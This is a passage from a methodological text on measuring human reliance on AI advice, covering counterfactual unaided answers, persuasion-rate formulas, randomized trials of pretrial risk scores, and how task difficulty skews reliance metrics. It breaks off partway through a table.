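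Some causes of reactivity are easy to remove. Researchers can leave the final form blank, so that keeping an answer takes as much effort as changing it. If the advice comes from a language model, they can generate it before the participant answers, or in a separate conversation, so that the model can't repeat the participant's mistake.

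## Estimating the AI's influence without an initial answer

Many workplaces show the AI's advice as soon as a case opens, so they have no initial answers, and asking for them could change how people use the advice. Researchers can still estimate how much the AI influences decisions. They define its influence as the difference between the answer a person gives to an item with advice and the answer the same person would have given to it without advice.

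Once a doctor has seen the AI's advice, nobody can observe the diagnosis they would have made without it. A two-stage study uses the doctor's initial answer as a substitute for that diagnosis. A one-stage study doesn't collect an initial answer, so it needs a different substitute.

Asking doctors afterwards how the AI influenced them is unlikely to work. In *When is using AI the rational choice?*, Lehner and Yeo (2025) expect experts to overestimate how often an AI misled them and underestimate how often it helped, because people are overconfident and mistakes look obvious in hindsight. They recount a malpractice suit that did not involve AI, over a cancer a radiologist had missed. The defence argued that radiologists who claimed they would have seen the cancer were judging with hindsight, but the plaintiff still won more than $800,000.

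Lehner and Yeo use a counterfactual outcomes matrix to sort cases by the truth, the decision made with the AI and the decision the person would have made alone. The table rearranges their invented cancer screening example, scaled to 1,000 patients.

| Patients | Right either way | Right only with the AI | Right only without the AI | Wrong either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 with cancer | 135 | 25 | 10 | 30 |
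| 800 without cancer | 550 | 90 | 70 | 90 |

The clinicians are right about 800 patients with the AI and would be right about 765 without it. The gain of 35 comes from 115 corrected diagnoses and 80 new mistakes. A comparison of overall accuracy with and without the AI would show only the gain, but the new mistakes can matter a great deal to a clinic, because a missed cancer often leads to a review and a correct diagnosis rarely does. With the values that Lehner and Yeo assign to each outcome, the AI raises the benefit from diagnoses from 0.18 to 0.40 per patient, but blame for the new mistakes reduces the clinic's own benefit to 0.15.

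### Withholding advice at random

The most direct way to fill in the missing answers is to show the AI's advice on a random subset of decisions and withhold it on the rest. Researchers can use the decisions made without advice to estimate what people who saw the advice would have decided, on average, without it. They can also generate the advice that was withheld, so they can measure how much showing advice raises agreement with it, separately for correct and wrong advice.

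Suppose many people like the one in the running example answer its 100 items, some with advice from the start and some without. If people treat the advice as they did in the two-stage study, the results will be:

| AI's advice | Agreement without advice | Agreement with advice | Increase | Largest possible increase | Share of contrary advice adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (70 items) | 64.3% | 78.6% | 14.3 points | 35.7 points | 40% |
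| Wrong (30 items) | 50% | 70% | 20 points | 50 points | 40% |

The last column comes from rearranging the earlier formula for agreement:

share of contrary advice adopted = (agreement with advice − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without)

The 40% equals the person's RAIR (10/25) for correct advice and the harmful switch rate (6/15) for wrong advice. Wrong advice raised agreement by more than correct advice did, but only because fewer people already agreed with it, so the increases alone would be misleading.

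Economists use the same formula to study persuasion. *Identifying the Effect of Persuasion* (Jun and Lee, 2018) defines the persuasion rate as the share of people who act as a message urges, among those who would not have done so without it. A well-known application estimates how many viewers Fox News persuaded to vote Republican. The rate leaves out people who would have done so anyway, and so excludes what Jun and Lee call "preaching to the converted".

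Splitting the cases by whether the AI was correct also lets us fill in the counterfactual outcomes matrix. If people only move towards the advice, the AI can only fix mistakes when it is right and only cause them when it is wrong. In the running example, it therefore corrected ten answers (14.3% of the 70 cases where it was right) and caused six new mistakes (20% of the 30 where it was wrong). These figures are averages, so we can't tell which ten answers the AI corrected.

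With more than two options, the formula for wrong advice gives the switch rate rather than the harmful switch rate. People may also ignore advice on the screen. In that case, as Jun and Lee show, the formula gives the lowest possible value for the effect of reading it.

### When people abandon confirmed answers

The calculation assumes that nobody abandons an answer because the AI confirms it. But a doctor who dislikes the AI might start to doubt a diagnosis and drop it after learning that the AI agrees. The increase in agreement would then be the number of people who moved towards the advice minus the number who moved away.

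Without the assumption, the averages are consistent with a wide range of adoption rates. On the 70 items with correct advice, 45 answers match the AI's when people don't see the advice, and 55 match when they do. The increase of ten could come from ten answers switching to the advice and none switching away. It could also come from all 25 answers that disagreed switching to the advice while 15 of the 45 that agreed switched away, since 45 − 15 + 25 = 55. The share of disagreeing answers that switch to the advice is therefore between 40% (10/25) and 100% (25/25).

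On the 30 items with wrong advice, agreement rises from 15 to 21. At the extremes, either six people switched to the AI's answer and nobody left it, or all 15 who disagreed switched to it and nine of the 15 who agreed left it. The switching rate among those who disagreed is therefore again between 40% and 100%, so discrimination could be anything from −60 to +60 points.

In *Persuasion Effects in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2025), Jun and Lee give the general limits, which nobody can narrow using the averages alone:

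lower limit = (agreement with advice − agreement without) / (1 − agreement without), or 0 if that is negative

upper limit = agreement with advice / (1 − agreement without), or 1 if that is greater than 1

The upper limit is more useful when people rarely reach the AI's answer alone. If advice raises agreement with the AI from 20% to 50%, then between 37.5% and 62.5% of the people who would have answered differently on their own must have adopted the AI's answer.

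The upper extremes in the running example are hard to believe, since they require people to drop a third of the right answers and 60% of the wrong ones that the AI confirms. A small amount of backing away is more plausible, and its effect is easy to calculate:

error in the estimate = share of confirmed answers abandoned × agreement without advice / (1 − agreement without advice)

If people abandoned 2% of confirmed answers, the formula would underestimate RAIR by 3.6 points and the harmful switch rate by 2 points, so people who switched at random would seem to do slightly worse than random.

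The assumption held up well for wrong advice in the art and dermatology data that Liu reanalysed. Applying the formula to the average accuracies in those data would give a harmful switch rate within one point of the actual rate.

### Choosing the comparison answers

The unaided answers can come from different people or from the same people on other items. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), each clinician reviewed four patient cases and received AI advice on all but one, chosen at random. To grade the advice, the researchers sampled the unaided decisions that agreed with the AI and used them to estimate how good decisions would have been if clinicians had always followed it. They then divided the cases into those with good and poor advice.

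Giving the same people advice on some items and withholding it on others requires fewer participants, but their unaided answers may reflect what they have learned from earlier advice. They may also draw conclusions from the absence of advice. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, researchers told one group that the AI would give advice only when its input was likely to help, although they had chosen the items without advice at random. Someone who believes this could infer from missing advice that the item is easy or that the AI is unsure. Researchers who withhold advice only to measure its influence should tell participants that it is withheld at random.

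Berger and colleagues had to estimate reliance from separate groups in four of their ten data sets. They applied the formula to each item and averaged the results. Applying it to the average agreement instead can give a very different result. Suppose advice raises agreement from 90% to 100% on an easy item and from 10% to 28% on a hard one. People adopted all of the contrary advice on the easy item and 20% on the hard one, which averages to 60%. Across both items together, they adopted 28% of the contrary advice, because most of the disagreement was on the hard item.

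Berger and colleagues also counted the rate as zero when agreement with the AI fell, or when everyone in the unaided group already agreed with it. Counting falls as zero makes the average too high, because chance alone will produce some rises and some falls, and only the rises count. Items with unanimous agreement can't be used to measure switching, so counting them as zero makes the average too low. The overall figures of 34% for correct advice and 20% for wrong advice may therefore be too high or too low.

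Two of the other data sets come from an experiment in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips without diagnostic advice, and then again with advice at least two weeks later. The long gap makes people less likely to defend their first answer, but people also sometimes change their answers without advice. If an endoscopist would change one diagnosis in ten on a second viewing, about 10% of the cases where the first diagnosis differed from the AI's would look like switches to the AI, even if the endoscopist ignored it. Having a group diagnose the clips twice without advice would measure how often this happens.

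### Judges and pretrial risk scores

Researchers can withhold advice at random in real workplaces too. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides after an arrest whether to require cash bail or accept a "signature bond", which requires no deposit. An algorithm, the Public Safety Assessment, uses the arrestee's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime. Another formula turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge saw the assessment in a randomly chosen half of cases. The interim data cover 1,891 first arrests.

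*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar trial in Utah with 9,855 cases. The table applies the persuasion formula to the published counts and percentages from both trials.

| Trial | Recommendation | Agreement without the assessment | Agreement with it | Share of contrary recommendations adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | Signature bond | 85% | 89% | 23% |
| Wisconsin | Cash bail | 43% | 52% | 15% |
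| Utah | Release without bail | 20% | 28% | 10% |
| Utah | Against such release | 85% | 84% | None |

Judges' overall agreement with the algorithm in Wisconsin rose by 5.6 points, with a standard error of 2.0. When the two disagreed, the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge in Wisconsin and more lenient in Utah. Judges in both places kept most of their own decisions.

These rates combine correct and wrong recommendations because the right decision is not known in every case. Ben-Michael and colleagues count cash bail as the right decision if the arrestee would commit a crime or miss court after release on a signature bond. When the judge requires cash bail, nobody can observe what the arrestee would have done on a signature bond. This is known as the selective labels problem.

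Random assignment still shows whether the judge makes more mistakes with the assessment than without it. In an invented example, the algorithm recommends cash bail in 1,000 cases in each group, and the judge releases some of these arrestees on a signature bond.

| Released against the recommendation | Without the assessment | With the assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed out of trouble | 400 | 340 |
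| Did not stay out of trouble | 100 | 70 |

Both groups should contain about the same number of arrestees who would stay out of trouble if released. If the judge released 60 fewer of them with the assessment, 60 more must have faced unnecessary bail. The judge also made 30 fewer releases that ended badly, so the assessment added 30 mistakes overall. We can calculate this change without knowing the total number of mistakes in either group.

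For cash-bail recommendations, the same reasoning gives RAIR and the harmful switch rate, if the judge never abandons a decision because the algorithm agrees with it. Without the assessment, the judge wrongly released 100 arrestees against the algorithm's advice. Seeing the assessment would have corrected 30 of these decisions, so RAIR is 30%. The harmful switch rate is 60/400 = 15%. Neither rate can be calculated for signature-bond recommendations, because a judge who rejects one requires bail, and the outcome on a signature bond is then not observed. For these recommendations, the data are enough to calculate how many right and wrong decisions changed, but not how many could have changed.

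The method requires that the assessment affect arrestees only through the judge's decision, so arrestees must not know whether the judge saw it. Seeing the assessment in one case must also not affect the judge's decisions in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible, but a judge could still learn patterns in the algorithm's assessments and apply them to other people's cases.

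They found no significant change in the judge's error rate for missed court dates, new crimes or new violent crimes. When they separated the results by recommendation, they found no sign that the judge had become better at overriding the algorithm. Nobody had followed the algorithm automatically, so they could only put bounds on how it would do by itself, but those bounds were enough to show that it would impose more unnecessary bail than the judge. The same was true of Llama 3, a Meta language model that they asked to decide the cases.

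A judge may also want to know whether bail would prevent the crime, which depends on what the arrestee would do under each decision. Nobody can observe both outcomes, just as nobody can observe a doctor's answer to the same case with and without advice. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) gives a medical example, where nobody can identify the patients who would survive only if treated. Researchers have therefore mostly calculated limits rather than exact values. Imai and colleagues get exact values by restricting how the losses assigned to the outcomes combine and by assuming that they recorded everything that could have influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. The second assumption is unusually plausible in Utah, where judges decided from written files that the researchers obtained.

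### Alert thresholds and updated models

Some software shows an alert only when a risk score passes a threshold. A hospital that can't withhold such alerts at random could compare patients just above the threshold with those just below. The two groups should be nearly identical apart from the alert, so a jump at the threshold in how often doctors order treatment would show the alert's influence. Jun and Lee work out the persuasion rate for such comparisons, although their examples concern newspapers and political media. The estimate applies only to patients near the threshold, and an alert could have more or less influence in clearer cases.

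Software updates create another problem, because a hospital can't run a new trial for every version. *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness* (Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues, 2026) shows how to calculate limits on the effect of a new model from an earlier trial. Researchers run the new model on the earlier trial's patients and check whether each prediction would have been right. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a patient than a wrong one. If the old model was wrong about a patient and the new one is right, the patient should do at least as well with the new model.

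The second main assumption is that people follow a model more readily when it performs better on similar cases, and that this helps patients when the model is right and harms them when it is wrong. Both assumptions can fail, for instance if doctors do the opposite of what a model recommends. If the earlier trial included two models, researchers can partly check the first assumption by looking at patients for whom only one model was right. Worse average outcomes with the correct model would refute that assumption. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues found in a partly simulated study that taking into account whether a model was correct can narrow the limits, but they have not yet compared those limits with the results of a real second trial.

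### Right and wrong advice on the same item

An experimenter can also show everyone advice and randomly choose whether it is correct or wrong for each item. Vodrahalli and colleagues similarly moved the advice at random, either a fifth of the scale towards the correct response, a fifth away from it, or not at all. A real AI's errors may fall on items that are also hard for people, but random assignment makes the items with correct and wrong advice equally difficult on average.

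On two-option items, if nobody backs away from confirming advice,

accuracy with correct advice − accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − unaided accuracy) × RAIR + unaided accuracy × harmful switch rate

This difference measures how much the advice matters, but it combines good and bad influence. Suppose accuracy is 76% with correct advice and 36% with wrong advice. If unaided accuracy is 60%, RAIR and the harmful switch rate are both 40%, so people adopt advice indiscriminately. If unaided accuracy is instead 50%, RAIR is 52% and the harmful switch rate is 28%, so people are much better at telling correct advice from wrong advice. The two observed accuracies fit both cases, so the experiment also needs some people to answer the items without advice.

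Invented errors can also be easier or harder to notice than a real AI's errors, so results from such an experiment may not apply to a real system even if the comparison is fair.

### Predicting the unaided answer

A statistical model can predict what a person would have answered without advice if other people have answered the same items without it. This assumes that, without the advice, people who saw it would have answered like similar people who did not. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) takes a related approach to predicting behaviour, treating AI assistance as a nudge that changes how a person weighs the information about an item.

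Predicted answers can't simply replace initial answers, because prediction errors can look like switches to the AI's answer. Suppose someone ignores the AI but agrees with it on 60% of two-option items, and a model predicts 80% of their answers correctly, with errors unrelated to the AI's advice. On 32% of items, the model correctly predicts that the person will disagree with the AI. On another 12%, it predicts disagreement but the person agrees. A researcher who treated these predictions as initial answers would count that 12% as switches, giving a switch rate of 27% (12/44) for someone who never switched. Using the average predicted agreement in the persuasion formula avoids this problem, because prediction errors then matter only if they make that average wrong.

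Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, developed a more detailed version and compared its results with two-stage data. They asked people to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as "cat", "truck" and "oven". Each of the 60 people in the one-stage experiment classified 192 images with an AI's help and 64 without it, in alternating blocks. Another 75 took part in a two-stage experiment. The researchers trained three AIs, one worse than people on average, one about as good and one better. Each participant worked with one of them and learned the right answer after every image.

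The unaided answers let the researchers estimate how able each person was and how hard each image was, and from these the chance that a person would classify a particular image correctly alone. Their model then assumes that people keep any answer the AI confirms, and otherwise switch to the AI's answer with some probability. When the AI is right,

chance of a right answer = chance of being right alone + (1 − chance of being right alone) × probability of switching

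If someone has a 60% chance of being right alone and a 76% chance with correct advice, the probability of switching is 16/40 = 40%. This applies the persuasion formula to individual people and images. The model also lets the probability of switching vary with the person's confidence, the AI's confidence and which of the three AIs gives the advice. When the AI is helping, the person's confidence before seeing the advice is also unobserved, so the model estimates it.

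When the AI is wrong, the model assumes that a person's unaided mistakes are spread evenly over the 15 wrong categories. Someone with a 40% chance of being wrong would then choose the AI's wrong answer less than 3% of the time, so the model counts almost all agreement with wrong advice as switching. But people and AIs may well confuse the same things. If both would label a distorted image of a cat as a dog, the model will wrongly count some of this agreement as reliance.

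In the model, the probability of switching also does not depend directly on whether the advice is right. The model can represent people adopting correct advice more often than wrong advice only if their confidence or the AI's differs between the two cases. It would not capture a person's ability to spot the AI's errors in some other way, so it is better suited to estimating the switch rate than RAIR and the harmful switch rate separately.

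Tejeda and colleagues report that the model reproduced all the main patterns in the one-stage data and could also predict answers they had not used to fit it. The pattern of advice-taking it inferred resembled the switching they observed directly in the two-stage experiment. In both, people were more likely to adopt advice when they were unsure, when the AI was confident, and when the AI was more accurate overall. Accuracy with the AI's help was also similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% for the three AIs in the one-stage experiment and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-stage one. These differences between the experiments could easily be chance, because each had only 20 to 25 people per AI.

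This is good evidence that one-stage data can show when people rely on an AI more, but weaker evidence that they can show how much people rely on it. The inferred and observed switching probabilities differed somewhat, which could be due to errors in the model, differences between the two groups of people, or the effect of answering first. Fogliato and colleagues' study of radiologists suggests that answering first can have a large effect.

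Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning people to answer the same items with no advice, with immediate advice, or with advice after an initial answer. They could test the persuasion formula by applying it to the third group's initial and final answers and comparing the result with the switches those people actually made. They could then apply the formula to the other two groups to measure how much people rely on the AI without being asked for an initial answer.

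## How AI accuracy and task difficulty distort the scores

RAIR is measured on items where only the AI was initially right, and RSR on items where only the person was. Neither set is a random sample of the task. People make most of their mistakes on hard items, so hard items dominate RAIR. RSR uses items the AI got wrong, which may be mostly of one kind, such as blurred scans.

This selection matters because people treat advice differently on easy and hard items. Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, studied lie detection with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, a 1950s American game show in which three contestants claim to be the same person and two are lying. Participants guessed who was telling the truth, saw GPT-4's guess, and could switch to it. They switched more often on transcripts they found difficult, and less often when they were confident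 in their own guess.

The same experiment shows how an AI's accuracy can vary with task difficulty. GPT-4 had guessed correctly on 74 transcripts and wrongly on 58. The researchers used these to create three advisers, each with its own five transcripts, which were right on one, two or three of the five. Before seeing any advice, people were right on 28% of the weakest adviser's transcripts, 41% of the middle one's and 37% of the best one's, where random guessing would give 33%. So the people who got the worst advice also had the hardest transcripts. With only five transcripts per adviser, some of this difference is probably due to chance.

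In the study by Xu and colleagues, the questions that the model got wrong were also harder for people. Even those who rejected the AI's suggestions on these questions were right only 28.9% of the time, compared with 22% for people who adopted one.

### Two AIs with the same accuracy

An invented example shows how much the scores can change. Suppose a person answers 50 easy and 50 hard two-option items. Without the AI, they get 90% of the easy items and 50% of the hard ones right. When the AI contradicts them, they adopt its answer 20% of the time on easy items and 60% on hard ones, whether or not it is correct. Among items of the same difficulty, their mistakes are unrelated to the AI's.

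Two AIs, Model E and Model H, are each right on 80 of the 100 items. All 20 of Model E's errors are on easy items, and all 20 of Model H's are on hard items.

| | Model E (errs on easy items) | Model H (errs on hard items) |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI right | 28 items (3 easy, 25 hard) | 20 items (5 easy, 15 hard) |
| Only the person right | 18 items (all easy) | 10 items (all hard) |
| RAIR | 56% | 50% |
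| RSR | 80% | 40% |
| Discrimination | +36 points | −10 points |
| Switch rate | 42% | 53% |
| Overreliance rate | 28% | 80% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 74% |

With Model E, the person accepts 20% of the three corrections on easy items and 60% of the 25 on hard items, so RAIR is (0.6 + 15)/28 = 56%. Harmful switches can happen only on easy items, where the person switches 20% of the time, so RSR is 80%. With Model H, RAIR is (1 + 9)/20 = 50%. Harmful switches can happen only on hard items, where the person switches 60% of the time, so RSR falls to 40%.

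The person uses advice the same way in both columns, but with Model E they meet both the 2022 and the 2023 definitions of appropriate reliance, because both rates are above 0.5 and their final accuracy is higher than the AI's 80% and their own 70%. With Model H they meet neither definition. If a researcher tested one interface with Model E and another with Model H, the first would look far better even if the two were equally good.

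The 36 points are calculated correctly, and this person does gain more from Model E, because they rely on advice where they are weak and Model E is reliable there. But the score does not measure whether they can recognize a wrong answer. On any given kind of item, they adopt good and bad advice equally often.

Discrimination stays above zero even when the AI's errors are spread evenly across easy and hard items. With ten errors on each kind, RAIR is 53% and the harmful switch rate is 34%, a difference of 19 points. Of the 24 items that count towards RAIR, 20 are hard, because people make most of their mistakes on hard items. Of the 14 that count towards RSR, nine are easy. A difficulty effect of this size would be more than enough to produce the 14 points that Berger and colleagues found across their ten data sets, although the effect in their tasks may have been smaller.

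### Adding errors to the test items

Researchers often change the mix of correct and incorrect AI advice on purpose. The hotel-review classifier is right 86% of the time, so it would be wrong on only about two of 16 reviews, and a typical participant would initially be right on about one of those. RSR would then depend on a single decision per person. Schemmer and colleagues took four reviews from each of four groups: deceptive reviews that the classifier caught, deceptive reviews that it missed, genuine reviews that it passed and genuine reviews that it wrongly flagged. This lowered the classifier's accuracy in the study to 50%.

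Such oversampling changes any measure that combines cases of correct and wrong advice, including the agreement rate, the switch rate and final accuracy. It does not by itself change RAIR, RSR or the overreliance rate, because each is calculated from only one of the two kinds of case. The published rates can be used to estimate roughly how well the same participants would have done with the classifier's usual mix of right and wrong advice. The estimate assumes that they would have treated advice the same way, and that their own accuracy was the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.

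| | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy, AI right on 50% (measured) | Final accuracy, AI right on 86% (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 56% | 54% | 65% |
| Verdict and highlighted words | 54% | 56% | 67% |

On the chosen reviews, the advice made little difference and both groups did better than the AI. With the usual mix, the advice would have raised accuracy by about nine points in one group and 13 in the other, but both groups would still have been around 20 points below the AI. The experiment seems to show people coping well with a poor adviser, but the same behaviour in ordinary use would waste much of the benefit of a good one.

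Whether people would behave the same way depends on what they notice. The participants got no feedback on the 16 reviews, so they could judge the classifier mainly by how often it contradicted them. Because they were right only slightly more than half the time, it would have contradicted them on about 50% of the chosen reviews and 46% of ordinary ones, a difference they would hardly notice. An expert who is right 95% of the time would see disagreement rise from about 18% on ordinary reviews to 50% on the chosen ones. Oversampling is therefore riskier with skilled participants, who may come to distrust an AI they would have trusted at work.

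Taking equal numbers from the four groups can also change the mix of errors people see. If a classifier mostly errs by missing deceptive reviews, equal sampling overrepresents its false alarms. RSR will then be distorted if people catch one kind of error more easily than the other.

### Advice that is never wrong

The October 2026 study *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* asked 455 people to make eight personal-finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Each decision had four or five options, two of them good, and the AI recommended a good one whenever it gave advice. It advised one group on every decision and withheld advice from the other group on two of the earlier decisions.

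The study measured reliance in the last two decisions, where the AI always recommended something other than the person's initial choice. If someone had already picked a good option, the AI recommended the other good one. This removes overlap, because every item is an initial disagreement. Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills most highly, those whose AI had sometimes abstained adopted 53% of its recommendations, compared with 38% for those whose AI always advised. Among everyone else, the figures were 68% and 73%.

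Because there was no bad advice, these results measure only how readily people take good advice. RSR and the overreliance rate would both be zero divided by zero, and discrimination can't be calculated without RSR. A share like RAIR can still be calculated from the people whose initial choice was poor.

The paper nevertheless suggests that abstention made the self-rated experts' reliance more appropriate, because their acceptance rose mainly when their initial choice was poor (an estimated effect of 0.97 in log-odds, against 0.50 when the initial choice was already good). But the difference of 0.47 has a standard error of roughly 0.65 if the two estimates are independent, so it could easily be chance. The paper also reports that the experts' final answers were more often right. Every recommendation in this design was correct, so accepting more of them could hardly have failed to improve the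 final answers. Finding out whether the experts had become more discerning or just more willing to accept advice would require a study in which some of the advice was wrong.

The design works well for the study's own question because differences in the quality of the advice can't explain the result. There is also tentative evidence that reliance can drift even when the advice contains no errors. Among the self-rated experts who always got advice, acceptance after a poor initial choice fell from 57% early in the session to 41% later (p = 0.08).

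### When people do change how they use advice

An AI's accuracy can also affect behaviour directly. Someone who learns that an AI is usually right has good reason to follow it more, and a measure of reliance should reflect that. Researchers can separate this effect from a change in the items by keeping the items and the advice fixed and varying only what people know about the AI's accuracy. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach did this by showing everyone the same predictions but stating different accuracies.

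Bhattacharya and colleagues did this for each of their three advisers. Before making their final choice, half the groups learned how many of the five guesses were right. The table shows the share of all transcripts on which people switched to the AI's guess.

| Adviser's accuracy | Accuracy hidden | Accuracy disclosed |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 22% | 14% |
| 40% | 24% | 17% |
| 60% | 25% | 23% |

Within a row, the transcripts and the advice are identical, so the fall in switching of eight points for the weakest adviser and seven for the middle one reflects a real change in behaviour. The two-point fall for the best adviser was not significant. In the disclosed column, switching rises by nine points from the weakest adviser to the best, but the transcripts and advice change too. In the hidden column, where only the transcripts and advice change, switching rises by three points. That leaves about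 six points attributable to what people had learned about accuracy.

The nearly equal rates in the hidden column don't prove that people were equally ready to switch in all three groups, because the rates are calculated over all transcripts, including those where the person and the AI already agreed. How often they already agreed may have differed between advisers.

People's expectations explain most of the pattern. Participants in every group expected the AI to be right on about three transcripts out of five. The disclosed accuracy was therefore lower than expected for the two weaker advisers and about as expected for the best one. When its accuracy was hidden, the weakest adviser made people significantly less accurate than they had been alone, and disclosure prevented this. Some people who knew that it was right only 20% of the time still switched to its guesses, although picking a contestant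 at random was more likely to be right.

People can also learn an AI's accuracy by watching it work. In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 US adults ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams from written prompts. The tool failed on one, three or five of the diagrams, either the simplest or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents for each diagram it drew correctly.

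Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. This six-cent drop is small compared with the 20-cent drop in the average value of an attempt, which is 45 cents for a tool that succeeds 90% of the time and 25 cents for one that succeeds half the time. However, participants had to write the prompts themselves and may have doubted their own prompts as much as the tool.

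The comparison between errors on simple and complex diagrams is closer to the case of Models E and H. Anthis and colleagues expected failures on simple diagrams to put people off more, because people would find them surprising. Bids averaged 23 cents after failures on simple diagrams and 25 cents after failures on complex ones, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.16). If the placement of errors hardly affects behaviour, a large difference in scores between two AIs like Models E and H would come mostly from the items. The experiment supports this only weakly, because the data are also compatible with a gap of about three cents, which is as large as the effect of seeing three errors instead of one. People might also have changed which tasks they wanted to use the tool for without changing their average bid.

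### Harder tasks

Raees and Papangelis list task difficulty among the factors that made reliance less appropriate in the studies they reviewed, and note that researchers often ignore it when measuring reliance. They recommend checking whether the same measures give similar results for similar people on different tasks. The example of Models E and H suggests that the results will often differ, even for one person with one fixed habit.

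*Guided By AI* (2024) compared an easy and a hard version of a data-exploration task in which an AI suggested what to look at. People used the suggestions 57% of the time in the hard version and 50% in the easy one, a small but significant difference (p = 0.04). They therefore relied on the AI more in the version where it was less accurate. This could still be sensible if their own performance without the AI dropped even more than the AI's did.

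The study also found that overreliance was twice as high in the hard version, at 3.0% against 1.5%. These figures are the share of accepted suggestions that were wrong, which for someone who accepts suggestions at random equals the AI's error rate. A less accurate AI will therefore raise this share even if people choose as carefully as before, so the doubling can't be attributed to the participants without allowing for the AI's lower accuracy.

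A simulation can vary task difficulty and AI quality while keeping the decision rule the same. *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 agents who face a series of tasks. On each task, an agent works alone, accepts the AI's answer unchecked, or checks the answer, which takes some effort. The agents update their trust in the AI as they go. The table shows averages over the last ten of 100 rounds.

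| AI and tasks | Trust | RAIR | RSR | Overreliance | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good AI, easy tasks | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Good AI, hard tasks | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| Poor AI, easy tasks | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Poor AI, hard tasks | 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 |

Overreliance here is an average over all tasks, in which accepting a wrong answer unchecked counts as 1 and accepting a partly right one counts as a half. This differs from the overreliance rate used elsewhere, and it means that more AI errors directly raise the score. Regret is how much worse an agent's choice was, on average, than the best available one.

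RSR varies about sixfold between agents who all follow the same rule. Some of this variation comes from the agents' behaviour rather than the tasks, because their trust also differs between the four settings. Overreliance and regret are both highest on hard tasks, but overreliance peaks with the poor AI and regret with the good AI. Biswas explains that agents with the poor AI had little to lose by following it, since they would have done badly alone too.

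These results come from equations and settings that Biswas chose, not from data on people. They therefore show that a fixed rule can produce very different scores, but not how large the differences would be in a real workplace.

### Making the items comparable

The most thorough remedy is to randomise whether a person sees correct or wrong advice on an item, which also helps to estimate the AI's influence. This makes the overreliance and underreliance rates easier to compare, but not RAIR and the harmful switch rate, because the researcher cannot randomise whether the person is right. In the two-AI example, discrimination would still average 19 points if the AI errors were random, because the person's own mistakes would still fall mostly on hard items.

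Weighting can remove this remainder. The researcher sorts the items by difficulty, computes both rates at each level, and averages the differences with the same weights:

weighted discrimination = sum over levels of [weight × (RAIR at that level − harmful switch rate at that level)]

For the person in the example, this is 0.5 × (20% − 20%) + 0.5 × (60% − 60%) = 0, which correctly reflects that they adopt good and bad advice alike. The weights can be the shares of easy and hard items in the study or in the workplace the study is meant to represent.

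Weighting by difficulty requires both kinds of disagreement at every difficulty level. Model E never errs on hard items, so there is no harmful switch rate for them to weight. The researcher could compare the two rates on easy items only, but just three of those count towards RAIR. Matching, in which the researcher picks items with correct and wrong advice that people find equally hard, has a similar problem. If an AI errs mostly on very hard items, the errors that can be matched will be untypical.

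Difficulty also has to be estimated. This can be done from the answers of people working without AI, but an item that is hard for most people may be easy for a particular participant. Even on a single item, the people who get it right differ from those who get it wrong. Suppose 100 people answer a two-option item. Forty know the answer and never change it. The other 60 guess, half of them correctly, and switch 60% of the time when the advice contradicts their answer.

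| | Initially wrong, correct advice | Initially right, wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| People | 30 guessers | 40 who know and 30 guessers |
| Would adopt the advice | 18 | 18 |
| Rate | 60% | 26% |

Discrimination on this one item is 34 points, even though nobody has examined the advice. Comparing only people who were equally confident in their initial answers would bring it to zero, as long as their ratings are honest. Whether to remove this part of the score depends on the question. A hospital would want its doctors to know when they are guessing, but an interface designer who wants to know whether an explanation exposes errors should remove the effect of that skill.

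A statistical model can also allow for differences between items. Mishra and colleagues predicted whether each judgment of a used car's price was right, and gave every participant and every listing its own baseline. Accuracy varied little between participants but a great deal between listings, whose baselines had a standard deviation of 0.93 in log-odds. With an average accuracy of 64%, people would be right about 82% of the time on a listing one standard deviation easier than average, and 41% of the time on one that much harder. Each participant saw 16 of the 64 listings, so their accuracy depended more on which listings they saw than on individual differences.

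Part of this variation comes from the AI rather than from the cars. Participants were right on 72% of the listings where the advice was correct and 39% of those where it was wrong, and that gap alone could account for about two fifths of the variance between listings. GPT-5.1 produced all its advice beforehand, so everyone got the same advice on a given listing. If people seldom follow wrong advice on a listing, the statistical model can't show whether they noticed the error or the car just looked like a bargain. Baselines for each item make comparisons between interfaces fairer, because every interface is tested on the same listings. But they can't show how well people distinguish good advice from bad unless the advice on the same item is sometimes correct and sometimes wrong.

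Mishra and colleagues kept the AI equally accurate whether or not its separate verdicts agreed, which prevents differences in accuracy from distorting the comparison. But equal accuracy, which Models E and H also had, does not rule out that the errors in one set of listings were harder to notice than those in the other.

The easiest remedy is to report how many items both the person (initially) and the AI got right, how many only the person did, how many only the AI did, and how many neither did. With both Model E and Model H, the person was initially right on 70 items and the AI on 80, but these joint counts differ.

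| | Both right | Only the AI right | Only the person right | Neither right |
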